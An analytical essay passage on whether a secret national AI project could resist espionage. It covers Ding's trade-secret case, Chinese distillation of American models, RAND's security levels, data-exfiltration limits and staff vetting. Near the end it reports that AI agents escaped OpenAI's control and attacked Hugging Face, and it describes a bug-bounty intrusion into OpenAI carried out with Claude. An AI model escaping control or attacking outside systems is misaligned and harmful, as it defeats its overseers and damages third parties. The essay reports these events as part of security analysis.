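Ding's stolen plans are comparable to those for a plant that makes bomb fuel, like the Oak Ridge designs that Russell McNutt gave the Soviets. Plans like Ding's could help a rival with its shortage of compute, but the rival would still need factories able to make the chips.

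A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because he found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The trade-secret convictions stand, and on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, as Miller (2026) reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

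Aschenbrenner cited Ding's arrest in 2024 as probably "just the tip of the iceberg" of Chinese espionage. After the judge's ruling, the case is poor evidence of a Chinese state operation, but better evidence of weak security, since a disorganised thief kept copying files for almost a year. Investigators are more likely to catch clumsy thieves than good ones, so the known cases probably make spies look less capable than they are. Neither the verdict nor the ruling depended on whether the files had saved anyone time, so the case doesn't help to estimate *s*.

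### Distillation and the September 2026 warning

Distillation has no close atomic counterpart, because it works through ordinary access to a released product and the Manhattan Project had no customers. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, saves the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. Answers that include the model's reasoning are especially useful. All AI developers use the technique, often on their own models. Fedasiuk argues that nobody could enforce a ban on it, because any customer can turn a model's answers into training data. He objects that Chinese companies use fraud to distill models on a large scale.

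In September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, jointly warned that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies got round American restrictions by buying access through grey-market resellers known as "transfer stations". According to the agencies, Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, the model that alarmed Washington in July 2026.

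The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' work on models. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which is weak evidence, because a company can copy a great deal and still owe most of its progress to its own research. Some of their dates are also hard to reconcile. They say DeepSeek copied models including Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but Anthropic did not release Sonnet 4.5 until the end of September 2025. The discrepancy doesn't refute the main accusation, but it is a reason not to rely on every detail.

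A company that distils a stronger model needs a capable model of its own and chips to train it on. It also has to wait until the stronger model is available to customers, so it can't copy what a developer keeps in-house. Distillation is therefore better suited to following a leader than to overtaking one.

This helps defenders of a national project, because a secret project that released nothing would give rivals no answers to copy. Chinese distillation of commercial models is therefore not evidence that such a project would leak. Companies can't protect themselves this way because they need customers. Toner (2026) told senators that AI companies have to balance preventing misuse against making their products easy to use. A national project could avoid that trade-off only while it kept its models to itself. If it shared the peaceful benefits of superintelligence by giving other countries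 access to a model, as Aschenbrenner's bargain might require, those countries could distill it.

### How far behind China is

The best open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, are Chinese, and the best closed models are American, so the gap between them roughly measures the American lead. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts how many days open-weight models take to match closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177.

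Other measurements give a larger gap. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January on an index that combines many tests. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the gap in cybersecurity was four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Open models are also getting closer to the most capable closed ones, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

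The lead is probably longer than three months. Developers can tune a model to public test questions, which makes it look better than it is. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison based on 17 tests, found open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Nathan Lambert also finds that closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open models with similar scores. None of these comparisons includes the stronger models that American companies have not released.

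### Theft or independent work

All these gaps already reflect any past theft, so they measure *L* − *s*. A national project's defenders could reply that *L* itself is much larger. Testing that reply requires knowing how much of China's catching up is due to copying.

Events in the autumn of 2026 offer a rough test of whether Chinese developers depend on copying. After Kimi K3 came out in July, American companies strengthened their defences against distillation, and for two months Chinese developers released little that attracted attention. Many people took this as proof of dependence. In late October, Moonshot released K3.1 Pro. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that it scored 55 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, against 58 for the best closed model at the time. The Chinese commentator She Zongming (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, calls it the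 most direct counterexample to the claim that Chinese models rely entirely on distillation. He adds that Moonshot attributes K3's leap to its own architectural changes.

Moonshot has an obvious motive for saying so. It may have trained K3.1 Pro on answers it had collected before the defences improved, or found a way round them. The release still counts against the view that Chinese progress stops when copying becomes harder, but we can't tell from it how much copying contributed.

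Some critics of Chinese distillation say it explains only part of China's progress. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, calls it "part of the reason" for that progress being rapid, as quoted in Just Security. Fedasiuk wants sanctions on companies that distil through fraud, but he expects that stopping them would slow Chinese progress without ending it. He cites Moonshot's swarms of cooperating AI agents as something the company developed itself.

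The chip gap makes it harder to explain how quickly open models have caught up. Lambert finds it surprising that the closed models' lead did not grow, given how much more compute their developers have. In the illustration, a tenfold shortage of chips alone puts the rival a year behind, but most of the measured gaps are smaller. If the real shortage is roughly tenfold, distillation may explain the smaller gaps, but so may published research, good engineering or tests that overstate open models' abilities.

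Amazon's Ergo is 84 days further behind than K3.1 Pro, although Amazon is one of the world's largest owners of data centres. The two companies differ in their staff, methods and aims, so those 84 days are not a reliable measure of the value of distilling American models without permission.

These figures can be used to check the defenders' reply. Aschenbrenner wants a lead of one to two years, and by Raschka's measure the lead is about three months. Ending all theft would therefore produce a one-year lead only if theft now saves Chinese developers about nine months, and a two-year lead only if it saves them about 21. Nine months is possible, but 21 would mean that Chinese companies are close behind almost entirely because of copying, which their own research makes unlikely.

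## Whether a national project could keep its secrets

No government can prevent all theft, but defenders of a national project reply that it could prevent far more than Los Alamos did or AI companies do now. It would watch its main rival from the first day, and its computers could record every time someone opened a file.

### RAND's five security levels

The usual yardstick is a set of five security levels from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND. Each level is defined by the strongest attackers that its defences should usually stop. RAND worked from a list of 38 kinds of attack, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

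| Level | Strongest attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable state agencies in their top-priority operations |

SL5 is meant to stop agencies that may have more than a thousand staff and plan for years. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes how such an agency could recruit employees at every rank while its hackers attack the network and its logistics experts tamper with hardware on its way to the building. Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, says a project needs SL5 only if it is so strategic that keeping out such operations is critical, and Aschenbrenner's project would clearly meet that standard.

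Even SL5 would not guarantee secrecy. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) defines it as security that "could plausibly thwart" these operations. Some of the experts RAND consulted thought SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system would seriously hinder the best state agencies.

### Isolated computers and monitored staff

At SL5, the weights would stay on a completely isolated network, with most of the hardware's means of communication switched off. Guards would control the doors and keep out phones, cameras and USB drives. Engineers would also have to disguise the signals that computers give off as they work. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) describes a demonstration in which hackers worked out the structure of a small AI model just from the power its hardware used.

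Isolating a project does little good if its equipment arrives already compromised. Harris and Harris report that nearly all transformer substations contain Chinese-made parts that could allow sabotage, and that one Taiwanese company makes 70 percent of the world's supply of a chip used to manage servers. An intelligence official told them that the only guaranteed defence is to control the whole supply chain, from the mine to the installed machine, but no country could do that quickly.

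The staff are harder to secure than the building. According to AI Frontiers, the National Security Agency (NSA) tightened its controls after Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked its files in 2013. Two authorised people must now approve any high-risk task, monitors look for unusual behaviour, and independent auditors look for broken rules. Harris and Harris would add checks on employees' relatives and travel, and inspections of their personal phones and laptops.

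The two-person rule could make the project much more secure than Los Alamos was. If one employee in a thousand is a spy and the project pairs people at random, the chance that both members of a pair are spies is about one in a million. The known share of spies on the Manhattan Project was lower than one in a thousand. The real protection would be weaker than this calculation suggests, because spies may recruit colleagues and busy people approve requests without reading them. The rule also covers only what people do on the project's computers, and Fuchs learned most of what he gave away by doing his job.

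Nevo says that making the whole staff work in a vault is "very, very far" from what RAND suggests. Most work at an AI company doesn't require reading the weights of the best model, so the strictest rules would cover only small groups. Aschenbrenner calls the RAND report the best public guide, yet his own list puts all research staff in a secure facility. This may be partly because RAND's report is about weights, while Aschenbrenner also wants to protect methods, which many people know without ever touching the weights.

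### The size of the file

The large size of the weights file does give the defender one advantage. If the file is 2 terabytes (16 trillion bits), a thief needs about 44 hours to send it out at 100 megabits a second, the speed of an ordinary office connection. If the project limits all outgoing data to 1 megabit a second, the same theft takes about 185 days. That gives the project about half a year to notice the theft, and the model may be out of date before the transfer finishes.

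A thief can shorten the transfer by compressing the file. Rounding a model's numbers to a quarter of their original length often leaves it working fairly well, and would cut 185 days to about 46. The limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying the file out on a disk, so it works only together with searches and a ban on devices.

A limit on outgoing data suits a secret project better than a company, which has to send its models' output to customers. If a million copies of a model each write 50 tokens a second, at about four bytes a token, the text alone takes up 1.6 gigabits a second. A thief who could use all of that capacity could copy the model's weights in under three hours. A company can still put tighter limits on the machines that store the weights, and Anthropic included controls on outgoing data in the security measures it announced in May 2025. But a national project whose models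 worked mainly on its own research could set a very low limit for the whole site.

None of this protects a method that someone can remember. A ten-page description of a training method is about 30 kilobytes of text, which takes a quarter of a second to send even at 1 megabit a second. An employee who remembers the method doesn't need to send anything. Researchers from leading companies told Harris and Harris that a single insight can make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert can explain it to another in ten minutes.

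A project can protect its methods by letting few people know them and watching those people. The trading firms that Aschenbrenner cites keep their secrets, but a state, unlike a rival firm, can threaten an employee's family. So a project could guard its weights very well and still have its methods stolen.

### How long the defences would take to build

Harris and Harris, who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, spent a year studying how a national project might work and interviewed over 100 specialists, including intelligence officers, special forces operators and AI researchers. They support strong government involvement, but critics can draw on many of their findings.

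One security expert said that SL4 would take at least one and a half to two years and a "massive investment". Reaching SL5 would almost certainly require new data centres, because builders have to plan for features such as shielding from the start. A former Israeli intelligence operative said that even people who know cybersecurity underestimate how hard SL5 would be. Another former operative knew of no ultra-secure project of this size.

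These estimates date from early 2025, and the sources are anonymous. Harris and Harris also say that Chinese intelligence has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American companies, but they rely on the judgement of insiders and former officials and publish no proof. The construction times are easier to believe, since large data centres often take more than a year to build even without special security.

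The delay is awkward for the defenders. If the government started a project in 2027, the earlier of Aschenbrenner's two dates, it would reach SL4 in the second half of 2028 at the earliest, and SL5 after that. Until then it would have to do its most valuable work in buildings that China might be able to penetrate, or wait and use up its lead. Aschenbrenner foresaw this choice and wanted the security work to begin in 2024. Harris and Harris also want secure sites under construction before anyone decides on a national project.

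### What secrecy costs

Strict security also slows research after the buildings are finished. Researchers wait for permission to run experiments, see fewer of their colleagues' results and can't use some of the tools they want. Safety research may suffer more than most, because much of it involves running many different tests on the newest model, which the project guards most closely.

Aschenbrenner replies that secrecy is worth a 10 percent slowdown. In the earlier example, theft of the leader's methods cuts its lead from 24 months to 12. Suppose the project runs for three years and its rival otherwise moves at the same pace. With perfect secrecy at 90 percent speed, the project loses 3.6 months of progress and ends with a lead of about 20 months, compared with 12 without security. On these numbers, secrecy is worth having unless it slows the work by more than a third.

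If secrecy prevents only half of the loss, the break-even slowdown falls to one sixth. Aschenbrenner's 10 percent slowdown is an example, not a measurement, and the rules he lists, such as requiring several people to approve any code before it runs, could easily slow the work by more than that. His reply is still right about modest measures, which slow the work only a little and stop the easiest thefts.

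The project might also lose people. Dean Ball, then a researcher at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers that top engineers would sooner join a startup than live in rural North Dakota. AI researchers can choose among several rich companies, while a physicist who wanted to work on the bomb in the 1940s had few other options. A project that absorbed those companies would reduce the competition for researchers, but people could still quit or move abroad.

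Vetting is a harder problem. AI Frontiers reports that nearly half of top AI researchers come from China, judging by where they earned their first degree. The figure is an older one from the think tank MacroPolo and includes researchers wherever they now work. Harris and Harris quote a senior researcher at one of the American companies, who said that well over half of its researchers were born abroad and "a pretty high portion" were Chinese nationals. Harris and Harris also describe how the Chinese government pressures people through relatives in China, and conclude that a project would have to give up some talent for security.

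Excluding Chinese researchers would be a damaging and unreliable way to make that trade. Hall, Greenglass and Seborer were all born in the United States, so a rule against foreigners would have missed three of the four known spies at Los Alamos. Researchers the project turned away might also take their skills to its rival. In 1950 the American government stripped the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen of his security clearance. He left for China in 1955 and led its missile programme. Harris and Harris would prefer to clear more foreigners by expanding a scheme that already helps the national laboratories hire them.

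### Terrorists and superpowers

Perhaps a project doesn't need to keep China out. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief. They think it matters more to protect AI from terrorists than from superpowers. The United States can deter China by threatening to retaliate, as it has done with nuclear weapons, but threats would do little to deter a terrorist group planning to release a virus.

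On this view, SL3 or SL4 would prevent the worst thefts and cost much less than SL5. But intelligence officials told Harris and Harris that states often train or support criminal and terrorist groups, so stopping those groups takes many SL4 and SL5 measures. Russia is also a hard case because it may have enough chips to run a stolen model, though it lacks the means to train one.

A national project that could keep out terrorists but not China would make the world safer from terrorists, but it could still lose its lead over China, so the espionage objection would still apply. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang aren't trying to defend such a project. They oppose an American race for superintelligence and expect the great powers to restrain one another by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects.

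### Security in 2026

The leading companies don't yet have defences designed to stop a determined state. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that the published policies of twelve companies all cover the security of model weights, but *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies' actual security at roughly SL3. Anthropic's May 2025 measures were likewise meant to stop attackers other than states. In 2026 Anthropic admitted to errors in its security processes while developing Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. It thought the errors posed little danger with that model but said the same standard would be too low for stronger ones.

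Methods may be less well protected than weights. In July 2026 three researchers from Hacktron, a security startup, used Anthropic's Claude models to break into OpenAI, which pays outsiders to find security flaws. They took over employees' accounts and reached an internal code repository, Waqas (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity Startup Uses Claude AI to Hack OpenAI, Earns $6,500 Bug Bounty*. The repository held the company's algorithmic secrets but no model weights, according to *3个人+Claude，攻进OpenAI核心代码库！AI正在降低黑客门槛*, 张's summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting. The researchers stopped when they realised they might be looking at sensitive data, and OpenAI says they read only a little. Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude*, dates the break-in to June and says OpenAI issued a fix within 14 hours of the researchers' report.

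If three people could do this in a few days, a Chinese agency with a thousand staff probably could too, though the break-in doesn't prove that one did. The break-in also suggests that AI is making RAND's scale harder to apply, because a small group with a good model can now attempt what once took a much larger one. Defenders can use the same models, as OpenAI is doing. It announced in November that outside researchers would use its models to test its defences, and days later it also brought in Hacktron, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026).

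The models themselves are also a security risk. Two weeks before the Hacktron break-in, AI agents got out of OpenAI's control and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. After the two incidents, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to defensive work. An isolated data centre would therefore have to keep spies out and also contain the AI systems doing its research, and vetting and prison sentences don't work on those systems.

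The government has been slow to help protect AI from spies. On 21 July 2026 former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American counterintelligence had not kept up with Chinese efforts to steal AI, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, said the fight against terrorism after 2001 had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese spies in American companies. The White House had told security agencies to help protect AI but had not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework, although it had ordered one for quantum computing.

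### Government compared with companies

The break-in at OpenAI supports Aschenbrenner's low opinion of company security, but the government's record is mixed. It includes the theft of the clearance files and Snowden's leak from the NSA, the agency whose expertise Aschenbrenner most wants to use. Companies have had comparable failures. Russian hackers stole emails from Microsoft's executives, along with government emails that Microsoft stored. We can't judge from known breaches which side is more secure, because nobody knows how many attacks each has stopped or failed to notice.

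A national project run through contracts with AI companies, as Commissioner Kuiken expected, would start with those companies' employees, software and data centres. Merging the companies would leave fewer sites to guard, but it would also bring together secrets that rivals now keep from one another, so a well-placed spy could learn more. The project could limit this by dividing its staff into groups that don't share results, but that would slow the work further.

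The government has an advantage because it can make every company accept the same security burdens. A company that adopts strict security alone falls behind its competitors. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* argues that even a company devoted to safety shouldn't move to SL5 by itself, partly because less careful companies would then set the pace. RAND also names competitive pressure as a problem for voluntary security commitments.

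But the government could remove that penalty without taking over the work. It could require every leading company to reach the same security level, pay part of the cost, and have the NSA test the results. Harris and Harris recommend that the NSA start working directly with the companies whether or not there is a national project. These measures would provide much of the security that Aschenbrenner wants and could start sooner than a merger of the whole industry. A national project would keep the advantage of needing no customers, so it could cut its connections to the outside world and rule out distillation, but its staff would still know the methods.
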